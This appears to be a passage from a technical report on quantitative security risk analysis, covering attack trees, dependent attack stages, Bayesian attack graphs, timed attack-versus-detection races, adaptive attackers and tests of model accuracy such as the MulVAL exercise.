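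Attacker skill also affects which defences are worth buying. In the original example, a control that stops every unskilled attacker at the first stage would lower that stage's probability from 0.5 to 0.45. The number of successful attacks would hardly change, because unskilled attackers almost never completed the attack anyway. Multiplying the stage probabilities as if they were independent would suggest a 10% reduction.

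At an OR node, the same mix of attackers makes the independence assumption overestimate the chance of success. With two alternative routes, each with a marginal probability of 0.5, assuming independence gives 0.75. But a skilled attacker gets through at least one route with probability 0.99 and an unskilled one with probability 0.19, so the average is 0.59. The second route adds less because an attacker who fails on the first is probably unskilled. Only 18% of those who fail on the first route succeed on the second, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.59.

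The defenders can be a common cause too. Suppose an attacker passes each of two stages with probability 0.9 when the monitoring team is absent and 0.3 when it is alert, and the team is absent half the time. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but the true probability of passing both stages is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. An attacker who knows when the team is absent can raise it to 0.81 by attacking then.

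Some common causes make attackers who succeed at one stage more likely to fail at another. Suppose half of the attackers work fast and pass the first stage with probability 0.9, but set off alarms, so they pass the second with probability only 0.1. The other half work slowly and pass the first stage with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. Each stage again has a marginal probability of 0.5, but the attack succeeds with probability 0.09, below the product of 0.25. An analyst who doesn't know how two such stages are related can conclude only that the attack's probability of success is between 0 and 0.5.

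The analyst's errors can also have a common cause, such as a single expert who estimates every step and misjudges the attacker's ability. An earlier example gave each of three steps the distribution Beta(2, 10) and found a mean probability of 0.0046 that all three succeed, assuming that the uncertainties were independent. If the three steps instead depend on the same unknown, so that they all have the same probability, the mean is 0.011.

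### Separating skill from the strength of controls

*Calculating adversarial risk from attack trees*, by Pieters and Davarynejad, puts the attacker's skill into the tree explicitly. It defines "threat capability" as the result of an attacker's skill, which stays the same throughout the attack, and investment, which the attacker chooses. A "control strength" function then gives the chance of success for each level of capability:

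probability of success = c(t(s, i))

Here s is skill, i is investment, t converts the two into capability, and c is the control strength function for the step. Raising skill or investment never lowers the probability. The analyst can describe a company's defences once and then calculate the tree for different attackers.

The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the company faces equal numbers of strong and weak attackers, with these invented probabilities:

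| Step | Strong attacker | Weak attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive email | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unpatched public service | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Gain higher privileges | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reach the server | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Remove the data unstopped | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Whole attack | 0.273 | 0.006 | 0.140 |

The averages for the five steps match the numbers in the running example, and combining them directly gives 0.066. Calculating the tree separately for each attacker and then averaging the results gives 0.140. The 0.066 is still correct for the example as first stated, because the example's last three numbers were conditional stage probabilities. With this mix of attackers, the conditional probability of gaining higher privileges after entry would be 0.63, not 0.5.

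A shared budget can make one step less likely to succeed as another becomes more likely, because money spent on one is no longer available for the other. Pieters and Davarynejad therefore calculate the success probability of an AND node by finding the budget split that gives the highest product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose each of two necessary steps has a 0.8 chance of success if the attacker spends $10,000 on it and a 0.5 chance if the attacker spends $5,000. An attacker who splits $10,000 evenly between them has a 0.25 chance of completing both. An analyst who gave each step its full-budget probability would calculate 0.64 instead.

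The method needs a curve for each step showing how the chance of success rises with the attacker's capability. Pieters and Davarynejad use invented curves and suggest estimating real ones from penetration tests. That would require tests at several levels of skill and spending, and most companies pay for only one. A single scale of skill also leaves out specialization, since someone who is good at writing deceptive emails may know little about databases.

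### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian network represents each common cause as a variable. Every variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. For the four-stage attack, an analyst would add a variable for the attacker's skill and draw arrows from it to every stage and from each stage to the next. The table for the second stage would give a probability of success of 0.9 for a skilled attacker who has passed the first stage, 0.1 for an unskilled attacker who has passed it, and 0 for anyone who has not. Software can then calculate the probability of any outcome.

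Defenders can also update the network's probabilities when they observe part of an attack. If they see an intruder pass two of the four stages, the probability that the intruder is skilled rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The chance of completing the remaining two stages is then 0.80, whereas multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.25. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray use Bayesian attack graphs this way to revise a computer network's estimated risk as evidence of an intrusion comes in.

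A Bayesian attack graph applies the same mathematics to an attack graph, with a variable for each exploit or privilege. Frigault and Wang proposed an early version. Shared steps cause no difficulty because each step is a single variable, no matter how many routes use it. But Homer and colleagues point out that attack graphs often contain loops, which a Bayesian network can't have.

Their example is a company with a web server, a database server and staff workstations. An intruder who controls the web server can use it to infect the workstations of staff who visit the site, and one who controls a workstation can use it to attack the web server. The arrows therefore form a loop. A careless calculation would let control of the web server raise its own probability, even though an attacker who goes around the loop only regains a privilege they already had.

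Homer and colleagues designed an algorithm that handles both loops and shared steps. Its input is one number for each attack step, the probability of success once the attacker has everything the step requires. Its output is the probability that a "dedicated attacker", who tries every path in the graph, gains each privilege. Where two paths share a privilege, the algorithm considers separately the cases in which the attacker has it and lacks it, much as a decision diagram does. Within each case the remaining steps are independent, so it can multiply their probabilities, and it then weights each case by its own probability:

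P(A and B) = P(A | S) × P(B | S) × P(S) + P(A | not S) × P(B | not S) × P(not S)

Here A and B are two steps that depend on the same privilege S. With several shared privileges, the sum has a term for every combination of them, so large graphs can take a long time to calculate. For a loop, the algorithm lists the paths that enter it and reach a given point without visiting any point twice. It then calculates the chance that at least one of these paths works.

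For the example company, Homer and colleagues converted the complexity ratings in CVSS into probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for flaws of low, medium and high complexity. The results show the effect of different repairs:

| | No change | Patch web server | Patch workstations | Block workstations from database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Workstations | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.74 |
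| Database server | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Patching the web server hardly protects the database, because intruders can still reach it through a workstation. Patching the workstations protects it much better. Wrongly treating control of the web server and control of a workstation as independent would raise the estimated probability that the database is compromised only slightly, from 0.466 to 0.474. This error is much smaller than in the five-exploit example because the web server is hard to take over and adds little to the risk to the workstations.

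### Several flaws in one program

When Homer and colleagues tried the algorithm on real servers at Kansas State University, it gave almost every machine a probability close to 1. One server had 67 known flaws and another had four, but their results were 0.99 and 0.89. The system administrator thought the calculation overlooked the fact that ten flaws in one program are less dangerous than one flaw in each of ten programs, because an attacker who doesn't know a program may be unable to use any of its flaws. On the first server, 62 of the 67 flaws were in the Firefox browser.

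An attacker's knowledge of a program is a common cause that the attack graph doesn't show. It also matters when an attacker must take over two machines in turn and both have the same flaw. If exploiting the flaw works with probability 0.6, the algorithm multiplies 0.6 by 0.6 to get 0.36. But an attacker who has exploited it on the first machine will almost certainly succeed on the second, so the true probability of taking over both is close to 0.6.

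Wang and colleagues account for this effect in their measure of effort by lowering an exploit's resistance after the attacker has used a similar one. If an attack needs two similar exploits in either order, whichever the attacker uses first keeps its full resistance and the other gets the reduced one. If the exploits are alternatives, neither resistance is lowered, because an efficient attacker uses only one.

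Homer and colleagues instead added a point to the graph for each vulnerable program, representing whether the attacker can exploit that program. All of the program's flaws then succeed or fail together. Zhang, Ou and colleagues, in *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*, explain that each group takes the probability of the flaw that is easiest to exploit. With this change, the two servers' results became 0.98 and 0.73.

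The figures for the smaller server are consistent with two programs that have two flaws each. An attacker exploits each flaw with probability 0.6, provided that a user first opens harmful content in the program, which has probability 0.8:

- without grouping: 0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.672 for each program, and 1 − 0.328² = 0.89 for the server
- with grouping: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for each program, and 1 − 0.52² = 0.73 for the server

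Grouping probably overcorrects, because an attacker who fails with one flaw in a program may still succeed with another. The true value for these inputs is therefore likely between 0.73 and 0.89.

Even so, the administrator didn't accept that the servers were in such danger, because people rarely open a browser on a server. Homer and colleagues agreed that 0.8 was too high for the chance that someone opens harmful content. Lowering it to 0.05 would bring the smaller server's total with grouping down to 0.06, so this input affects the result far more than the treatment of dependence does.

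The study provides little evidence that the probabilities are right. The administrator's opinion prompted the grouping, so the new results' agreement with that opinion is weak support. Zhang and colleagues also followed seven servers from November 2010 to February 2011 and found that the results changed when the flaws did. For example, the estimated probability of an attacker gaining administrator rights on one server rose from 0 to 0.32 after a scan found a new flaw. But the scans were the model's input, so these changes show only that the model responds to its data as intended. Neither paper compares the probabilities with the outcomes of real attacks.

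### The numbers each model needs

A model of dependence is useful only if the analyst can find its inputs. The models differ widely in how much they require beyond the tree or graph itself:

| Model | Numbers required |
|---|---|
| Binary decision diagram | One probability for each leaf step |
| Chain of conditional stage probabilities | One probability for each stage, for a stated mix of attackers |
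| Skill and control strength | A success curve for each step, and the skill and budget of each attacker |
| General Bayesian network | A table for each variable, with a row for every combination of the variables that point to it |
| Algorithm of Homer and colleagues | One conditional probability for each attack step, plus any grouping of related flaws |

The main objection to Bayesian networks is that their probability tables quickly become too large to fill from the available data. A yes-or-no variable needs eight probabilities if three other such variables point to it, and 1,024 if ten do. A company may have records of only a few dozen intrusions, so most rows in the larger table would have no recorded cases. Experts would have to estimate those probabilities, and they would find it hard to answer a thousand similar questions consistently.

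Attack graphs don't need general conditional probability tables. If a privilege requires any one of ten exploits, the OR rule fills in all 1,024 rows. Homer and colleagues' algorithm relies on this, so it needs only one number per attack step. A single common cause also takes fewer numbers than a separate link between every pair of steps. For ten stages and two levels of skill, the analyst needs the share of skilled attackers and two probabilities for each stage, or 21 numbers in total. Describing every possible pattern of success and failure across ten stages would take 1,023. The saving assumes that skill is the only thing the stages have in common.

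Homer and colleagues concede that exact probabilities for the steps are "virtually impossible to obtain". They argue that a correct calculation is still useful because any odd result must then come from the inputs or the assumptions, so the analyst knows where to look. Their work at Kansas State University supports this, as they traced the implausible results first to the missing link between flaws in the same program and then to the value of 0.8. But a wrong result that looks plausible may go unnoticed.

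Multiplying marginal probabilities also requires data, because it assumes that skill makes no difference, and analysts usually have no evidence for that assumption. When there are no data on skill, an analyst can try several values for the gap between strong and weak attackers. In the four-stage example, the total is 0.0625 if all attackers pass each stage with probability 0.5. It is 0.124 if half pass with probability 0.7 and half with 0.3, and 0.328 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The marginal probability at each stage is 0.5 in all three cases, so trials that test each stage separately on different attackers could not distinguish them. A trial would have to follow the same attackers through several stages.

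## Adding time, detection and adversaries who adapt

The two criminals in the running example have 30 days to copy the records, and the company will cut off their access if it finds them first. Neither limit appears in the tree. If the company hired night staff and found intruders in half the time, the probability of removing the data would no longer be 0.5, but the analyst could not calculate the new value from the tree.

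### What a static tree leaves out

Analysts can attach times to the leaves of an ordinary tree, but the calculation then gives a time and a probability separately. In their PIN-code example, Budde and Stoelinga assume that stealing the notebook takes 1 unit of time and intercepting transactions takes 100. The fastest attack takes 1 unit, and the attack most likely to succeed has a success probability of 0.07. Neither number is the probability that the thief gets the code within 50 units, or before the owner changes it.

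Sequential AND nodes require steps to be completed in order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues handle them with a third combining rule, in addition to those for AND and OR. To find the shortest possible attack time, an analyst could take the minimum at an OR node, the maximum at an AND node whose steps run in parallel, and the sum at a sequential AND node. This gives only a best-case time, but the defender needs to know how likely the attacker is to finish by a given day.

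### Timed attack trees

In *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks* (2014), Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues give each leaf a probability distribution for the time the step takes. F(t) is the probability that the attacker has finished the step by time t. The last column of the table applies their rules to two steps that each take two days on average, with F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2).

| Node | When the attacker completes it | Probability of completion by time t | By day 4 |
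|---|---|---|---|
| OR | when the first child is finished | 1 − (1 − F₁(t))(1 − F₂(t)) | 0.98 |
| AND | when the last child is finished | F₁(t) × F₂(t) | 0.75 |
| Sequential AND | after the sum of the children's times | ∫₀ᵗ F₁(t − x) f₂(x) dx | 0.59 |

Here f₂ is the probability density of the time the second step takes. The integral sums over every way of dividing the available time between the two steps.

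The first two rules are the ordinary OR and AND rules, applied at a single time t. Arnold and colleagues prove that a timed tree without sequential nodes gives the same answer at time t as a static tree whose leaves hold the values F(t). A static tree therefore describes one moment in an attack whose steps all start at the same time. Few intrusions work like this, because an attacker usually can't look for an internal server before getting into the network.

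Treating sequential steps as simultaneous can double the estimated probability that an attack finishes in a given time. In one of Arnold and colleagues' examples, a robber breaks into a bank, opens the safe and escapes. The AND rule gives a probability of 0.57 that the robber finishes within one unit of time, and they report the same value from their timed calculation. But their own rule for sequential steps is to add the times, which gives about 0.28. The 0.57 is the probability that each of the three stages takes less than one unit, so the whole robbery could still take almost three.

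The OR rule also assumes that the attacker works on all the alternatives at the same time and at full speed. A large team might do that, but one person would have to divide their time among the alternatives.

In the model, every step also succeeds eventually, which is wrong for a step that is impossible against some targets. If only half of companies have the flaw that an attacker needs, and exploiting it takes two days on average, the probability of success within t days is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−t/2)), which never rises above 0.5 however long the attacker works.

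The calculation can become very large. Arnold and colleagues represent each distribution as a network of short random phases. A sequential node adds the sizes of its children's networks, while AND and OR nodes roughly multiply them. A program then removes phases that don't affect the result. For a tree with 12 leaves about stealing an exam paper, it reduced 15,121 states to 160, and the analysis took about nine seconds. A tree with 92 leaves about fraud with a home payment device would have needed about ten billion states. Arnold and colleagues split it into nine parts that shared no steps, and the analysis then took about nine minutes.

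A timed tree can also show which steps delay an attacker. Arnold and colleagues modelled Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and doubled the speed of one step at a time. Infecting the control computer twice as fast raised the chance of success within 40 days by 17.6%. Spreading through removable media twice as fast raised it by only 0.2%, because the software had several other ways to spread. They concede that realistic data on step times are hard to get and recommend the method mainly for "what if" questions like these.

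Defences also need times in the model, because a countermeasure may act only after an earlier event. In *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees*, Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga (2015) argue that earlier trees with countermeasures cannot represent actions that depend on one another in this way.

### The race between attacker and detection

The simplest timed model is a race between the attacker and the defender. Suppose an attack has three stages that take an average of two days each, and the company takes an average of six days to detect an intruder. Detection ends the attempt. All the times follow exponential distributions, so the chance of finishing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the work has already taken.

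During any stage, the attacker finishes at a rate of 1/2 per day and the company detects the attack at a rate of 1/6 per day. The chance that the attacker finishes first is the attacker's share of the combined rate:

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.75

If the attacker finishes the first stage undetected, the expected remaining time to detection is still six days, because an exponential waiting time doesn't depend on how long has already passed. The attacker therefore has the same 0.75 chance of finishing each of the next two stages undetected, and completes all three with probability 0.75³ = 0.42. For n stages that average m days each and detection that averages d days, the probability is (d/(d + m))ⁿ.

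The attacker's chance of finishing before being detected is below 50%, even though the attack and detection both take six days on average. The median detection time is 4.2 days, compared with 5.3 days for the attack. A few intruders stay hidden for weeks, which raises the average detection time to six days.

Halving the average detection time to three days lowers the attacker's chance of success to 0.6³ = 0.22, and doubling it to 12 days raises the chance to 0.63. If the average stays at six days but the company can't detect anything until the attacker has completed the first stage, the attacker has only two stages to finish before being detected, and the chance is 0.75² = 0.56.

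If the attacker also has to finish within six days, the probability of success falls from 0.42 to 0.32. The 30-day limit in the running example would make almost no difference, because by then the attacker has nearly always either finished or been stopped.

Multiplying 0.42 by the 0.15 for the last three steps of the running example would count detection twice, because the 0.5 for removing the data already includes it. The race should replace the detection part of that 0.5, and the step probabilities should then cover only technical failures.

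Published detection times are poor inputs for modeling the race between attack and detection. Dark Reading's *Attacker Dwell Time Still Too Long, Research Shows* gives figures from an old edition of an annual breach report, in which 87% of compromises took minutes or less and 68% took months or years to discover. The first figure covers only the time from the attacker's first action to the initial compromise of one machine, which excludes preparation and everything after entry. The second comes from successful breaches, so an intrusion that a company stopped on the second day may not be in the data. An analyst who used these figures to estimate a company's detection time would therefore overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

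### Do attack times follow an exponential distribution?

Arnold and colleagues suggest an exponential distribution when an expert can supply only an average time, because it adds the least information beyond that average. This is a reason to choose it when there are no data, but it doesn't show that attackers' times follow an exponential distribution.

Some of the earliest data came from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment designed for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students. They attacked a network of 22 workstations and one file server while other people were using it as usual. Every attacker had an ordinary user account, so the results don't measure how long it takes to break in from outside.

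*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed because they know too little. In the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the third phase, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, so success becomes rare again. The times between breaches in the standard phase fitted an exponential distribution.

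That supports the exponential assumption for competent attackers using familiar methods on a system they can already log in to. It doesn't justify using one exponential distribution for an entire intrusion, because the chance of success per hour would change as the attacker moved between phases.

Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. An exponential distribution fitted the times between intrusions less well than a lognormal one, and the time to a computer's first intrusion less well than a Pareto one. The lognormal and Pareto distributions both allow many short times and a few very long ones. The times also shortened with each successive intrusion on the same computer, which conflicts with the constant rate that an exponential distribution assumes.

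Holm's sample is far larger, but it consists of times between intrusions on a computer, which include long periods when nobody was attacking it. The student experiments recorded people while they were attacking. Holm's results are therefore strong evidence against a constant rate of intrusions per computer, but weaker evidence about how long a determined attacker needs for one stage.

The choice of distribution can change the result of the race even when the averages stay the same:

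| Assumption | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Each stage takes exactly two days | 0.37 |
| Stage times are exponential | 0.42 |
| Half of the attackers average half a day per stage and half average 3.5 days | 0.52 |
| Stage times are exponential, but detection always comes after exactly six days | 0.58 |

The time to detection is exponentially distributed in the first three rows. The third row mixes fast, skilled attackers with slow, unskilled ones, as in the four-stage example. The fast attackers beat detection 79% of the time and the slow ones 25%, though the average time per stage is still two days.

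*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) uses different distributions for different kinds of work. An attacker with a ready-made exploit for a known flaw needs one working day on average, with an upper limit. An attacker who has to find or write an exploit needs 5.8 days for each flaw tried and may never succeed. An attacker who has to wait for somebody to discover a new flaw faces an exponentially distributed delay, the only one of the three with a constant rate.

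The probability of having a ready-made exploit depends on the attacker's skill:

P = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

Here v is the number of known flaws in the machine, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the total number of known flaws, which was 9,447 at the time. McQueen and colleagues assume that a novice has 50 exploits and an expert has 450. For a machine with 20 known flaws, the formula gives the novice a 10% chance of having a suitable exploit and the expert a 61% chance. If neither can use any known flaw, the expert in the model waits about 21 days on average for a new one, and the novice waits about 193.

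These numbers have little data behind them. McQueen and colleagues chose the one-day average "somewhat arbitrarily" after comparing two sources, a general remark that preparing an attack takes a few days and Jonsson's finding that pairs of amateurs needed about four hours. One expert judged which of 20 flaws each type of attacker could exploit. The model is more useful for choosing the type of distribution for a step than for estimating the step's average time.

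Even a well-measured time may be the wrong kind of time. Olovsson and colleagues argue that security depends on the effort an attacker spends, including skill and money, because time when nobody is attacking is irrelevant. But detection often depends on calendar time. Suppose each stage takes 16 hours of work. An attacker who works eight hours a day finishes each stage in two days, while one who works two hours each evening needs eight. If the intruder's files stay on the network overnight and the company is equally likely to find them at any time, the full-day attacker has a 0.42 chance of completing all three stages, compared with 0.08 for the evening attacker. If only the attacker's activity can trigger an alarm, working fewer hours a day doesn't change the chance of success.

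### Detection that comes too late

Engineers who protect buildings handled this race long before anyone drew an attack tree of a computer network. They count a sensor only if, when it detects the intruder, he still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. An alarm at the vault doesn't help stop a theft if the thief needs four more minutes and the guards need ten.

Suppose an intruder passes three sensors, and the guards need ten minutes to respond:

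| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the intruder still needs | Leaves enough time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 20 minutes | yes |
| Door | 0.6 | 12 minutes | yes |
| Vault | 0.7 | 4 minutes | no |

The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one useful sensor works. If the sensors work independently, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. An analyst who wrongly counted the vault sensor would get 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.94, and would put the intruder's chance of avoiding interruption at 6% instead of 20%.

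Interruption means only that the guards arrive in time. If they then stop the intruder in 90% of cases, the site's overall chance of preventing the theft is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the guards arrived in three minutes, or if a stronger vault door delayed the intruder by another seven minutes, the third sensor would count and the probability of interruption would rise to 0.94 without any change to the sensors.

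The same rule applies to a computer network, where somebody has to read an alarm, decide that it is real and cut off the intruder's access. The three-stage race assumed that detection stops the attack immediately. If the company needs one day to respond, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.42 to about 0.50. Detection during the last stage is often too late, because the attacker may finish copying a database before anyone has read the alarm.

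### Attackers who watch and switch

An intruder who has studied a building won't choose an entrance at random. Physical-security engineers therefore calculate the probability of interruption for each path and judge the site by the path where interruption is least likely. Many probabilistic models of attacks instead assign a fixed probability to each of the attacker's options, and critics object that an intelligent attacker's choices don't have fixed probabilities.

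In a 2008 review, the US National Research Council criticised a bioterrorism risk assessment by the Department of Homeland Security. The assessment used a long event tree, a diagram that branches at each choice or chance event, and experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices. The Council's committee objected that terrorists observe defences and choose whatever best serves their aims, so their choices change when the defences do. It recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

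Assuming that attackers' choices stay fixed can give misleading results. In the running example, the total of 0.042 assumed that 80% of attackers choose the deceptive email and 20% the public service. Suppose staff training lowers the email's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1. With the same shares, the total falls to 0.018. But if all the attackers notice the training and switch to the public service, the total falls only to 0.030, so the fixed shares make the reduction look twice as large as it is.

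Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the difficulty remains even if the defender's experts are unbiased and perfectly calibrated, because the attacker may act on information the experts don't have. Suppose each of two entrances is open at half of all companies, independently of the other, and an attacker has time to try only one. An expert who gives each entrance a 0.5 chance of being open is perfectly calibrated. But an attacker who can find out in advance which entrances are open will succeed at the 75% of companies where at least one is open.

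More training for the experts would not correct this error. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work reasonably well across the different probabilities that attackers might act on, so that the defender doesn't have to rely on a single estimate of what attackers will do.

### Three replies to the objection

Game theory replaces the attacker's fixed choice with a best response. In the simplest version, the defender chooses a defence, the attacker observes it and takes the best remaining option, and the defender picks the defence that leaves this attacker with the lowest chance of success. Suppose the company can afford to halve the success probability of one step, and the attacker gets one try at entry:

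| Step that the company makes harder | Attacker chooses an entry at random | Attacker observes and picks the better entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0375 | 0.0450 |
| Deceptive email | 0.0263 | 0.0300 |
| Public service | 0.0300 | 0.0450 |
| One of the three later steps | 0.0188 | 0.0225 |

Protecting the public service lowers the random attacker's chance of success by a fifth but doesn't change the observant attacker's, because that attacker would send an email even if the service were unprotected. Under both models, it is better to protect a later step, which neither attacker can avoid.

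The observant attacker in the table knows every probability exactly, which few real attackers do. The result is a sensible upper limit for attackers who get one try at the listed routes, but it may exaggerate the danger from criminals who attack thousands of companies and have little reason to study any one of them. A more detailed game also needs the attacker's aims and costs, which the defender may know no better than the probabilities they replace.

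A defender can also limit what the attacker learns. In the earlier example of a monitoring team that is absent half the time, an attacker who knew the schedule raised the chance of passing two stages from 0.45 to 0.81. Changing the schedule at random would remove that advantage without adding any staff.

The second reply is to condition on a fixed attacker. An end-to-end success probability already assumes an attempt by a specified attacker, so it doesn't need the probability that somebody will choose to attack. This answers much of the Council's criticism, which concerned terrorists' choices between kinds of attack. The attacker still makes choices during the attempt, so the analyst has to specify how the attacker reacts to failure. For example, the attacker might try the email first and turn to the public service after a week without success. The resulting probability is conditional on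 that plan as well as on the attacker's skill.

Olovsson and colleagues point out that attackers and system owners each see only part of what is happening and change their behavior as they learn more, which causes "complex feedback". A fixed plan can include some of these reactions, but only those the analyst has thought of.

The third reply is to recalculate the tree after each defensive change. Arnold and colleagues do this for the stolen exam paper by deleting the steps that each defence blocks. The school can buy safe deposit boxes, which prevent the theft of a key, or forbid staff to email exams, which removes every attack on the mailbox. The email ban lowers the chance of a theft within the school's 12 opening hours by a third, more than the boxes do.

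An analyst who deletes a blocked branch from an attack tree also needs to update the times on the remaining branches if the attacker can move the saved effort to them. Suppose one attacker divides the working day equally between two alternatives, each of which would take four days on average with full attention. At half speed each takes eight days on average, and the first success comes after four days on average. If the company blocks one alternative and the analyst leaves the other at eight days, the model will wrongly show the average attack time doubling. The attacker can now work on the remaining alternative full-time and still needs four days on average, so the block adds no delay.

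### Does blocking one stage defeat the attack?

Hutchins and colleagues' claim that one mitigation disrupts the kill chain fails if the control sometimes lets an attempt through, or if the attacker can complete the stage another way or bypass it.

If an attacker passes each of the seven stages with probability 0.8, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.21. A control that stops 90% of attempts at one stage lowers this to 0.021. But if the attacker can make 20 independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.979²⁰ = 0.35. Repeating a failed technique wouldn't give the attacker 20 independent chances, because the same control would probably stop it each time, but changing the technique might. For example, the intruders whom Lockheed Martin blocked in March 2009 could have replaced the address and backdoor that gave them away.

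Blocking one method also differs from blocking a stage that every route must pass through. The school's email rule stopped all attacks on the mailbox but prevented only a third of the thefts, because the student could still break into an office or use the exam repository. In the running example, every listed route has to reach the server, so a control that cut that step's probability from 0.6 to 0.06 would lower the total from 0.066 to 0.0066. But the control would have no effect on an attacker who bribed an employee with access to the records. If the bribe works with probability 0.2, the true total would still be 0.205.

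McQueen and colleagues' case study shows that a large repair effort may do little to protect the easiest route. Security improvements removed 86% of the known vulnerabilities in an industrial control system, but the easiest route went through a component that lost only 42% of its own. The estimated time to compromise that component rose by just 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill. In the three-stage race, making one stage take 30% longer would lower the attacker's chance of success only from 0.42 to 0.39.

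A control that attackers can eventually get past may still be worth buying if it delays them for long enough. If it lengthened one stage of the race from an average of two days to ten, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 0.42 to 0.21. This benefit depends on the company watching its network during the extra eight days. With no detection and no deadline, the delay would not change the attacker's chance of success.

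## Testing the estimates against real attacks and exercises

A company that estimates a 0.066 chance of losing its records in an attack and then survives one has learned almost nothing about whether the estimate is accurate, because the attack would probably have failed even if the true chance had been 0.3. Testing a model takes many attempted attacks with known outcomes. The tester also has to choose which property of the estimates to check, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

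### Ranking, calibration and routes

A model ranks targets correctly if attackers succeed more often against the targets with higher estimates. A correct ranking is enough for a company that only wants to know which server to repair first. To score the ranking, the tester pairs each target that attackers took over with each one that they didn't. The score is the share of pairs in which the target they took over had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

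Calibration matters when the company uses the number itself, for example to calculate an expected loss. The tester groups attempts with the same estimate and compares the expected successes with the observed ones. Suppose 200 attempts give these results:

| Estimate | Attempts | Expected successes | Observed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 21 |

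The top row suggests that the model underestimates how often unlikely attacks succeed. But the evidence is weak, because if the true success probability were 0.05, nine or more successes would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The other differences are well within what chance would produce.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the estimate p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

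Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

A lower score is better. For five attempts, the calculation might look like this:

| Estimate | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 0.94, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.188. A forecaster who knew only that two in five attempts succeed, and so always answered 0.4, would score 0.24. Halving all the model's estimates would still leave five of the six pairs in the right order, but it would raise the Brier score to 0.237, hardly better than always answering 0.4.

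Neither measure shows whether the model contains the routes attackers took, because the error from a missing route can offset an error elsewhere in the tree. To check this, the tester has to record the steps of each attempt and look for them in the tree.

### How many attempts a claim of 1% needs

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the tester needs a run of failures that would occur at most 5% of the time if p were 1%:

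0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ 299

A single success raises the requirement to 473 attempts. Smaller tests can be badly misleading, because even if each attempt had a 10% chance of succeeding, there would be a 12% chance that 20 attempts all failed.

Even 299 attempts may not be enough to confirm a true claim that an attack's probability of success is below 1%. If the real probability is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that all 299 attempts would fail. Estimating a probability of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 attempts.

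The Brier score is little help with such rare events because it barely penalizes a forecaster who calls them impossible. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a forecaster who always answers 0.01 scores 0.0099, and one who always answers 0 scores 0.0100.

Testers can get more successes to study by making the targets easier to attack. The results then apply to those easier targets, but they can still show whether a model distinguishes weak machines from strong ones.

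### The MulVAL test

Zhang and colleagues used MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs, for their study of university servers. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared its output with the results of two teams of human attackers. They knew of no earlier test of an attack-graph program against observed attacks.

The test used 199 virtual machines in eight fictitious organizations, some with only a few computers and others with several networks separated by firewalls. The machines ran ordinary Windows and Linux software, but Sommestad and Sandström deliberately made them more vulnerable than a typical company's so that the exercise would produce enough data. Some had not been updated for a decade. Scripts imitated staff by replaying the recorded computer use of 17 real people. The scripts opened every attachment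 and clicked every link they received, so attacks that relied on deceiving staff were easier than they would be against real people.

One team was made up of researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other of security specialists from the Swedish armed forces. The teams had 48 hours, starting at noon on a Tuesday in November 2012, to find secret keys hidden in the networks. They did not know which machines held the keys, and they used only publicly available tools and known exploits. They logged 134 penetration attempts and took control of 40 machines, each time with full administrator rights.

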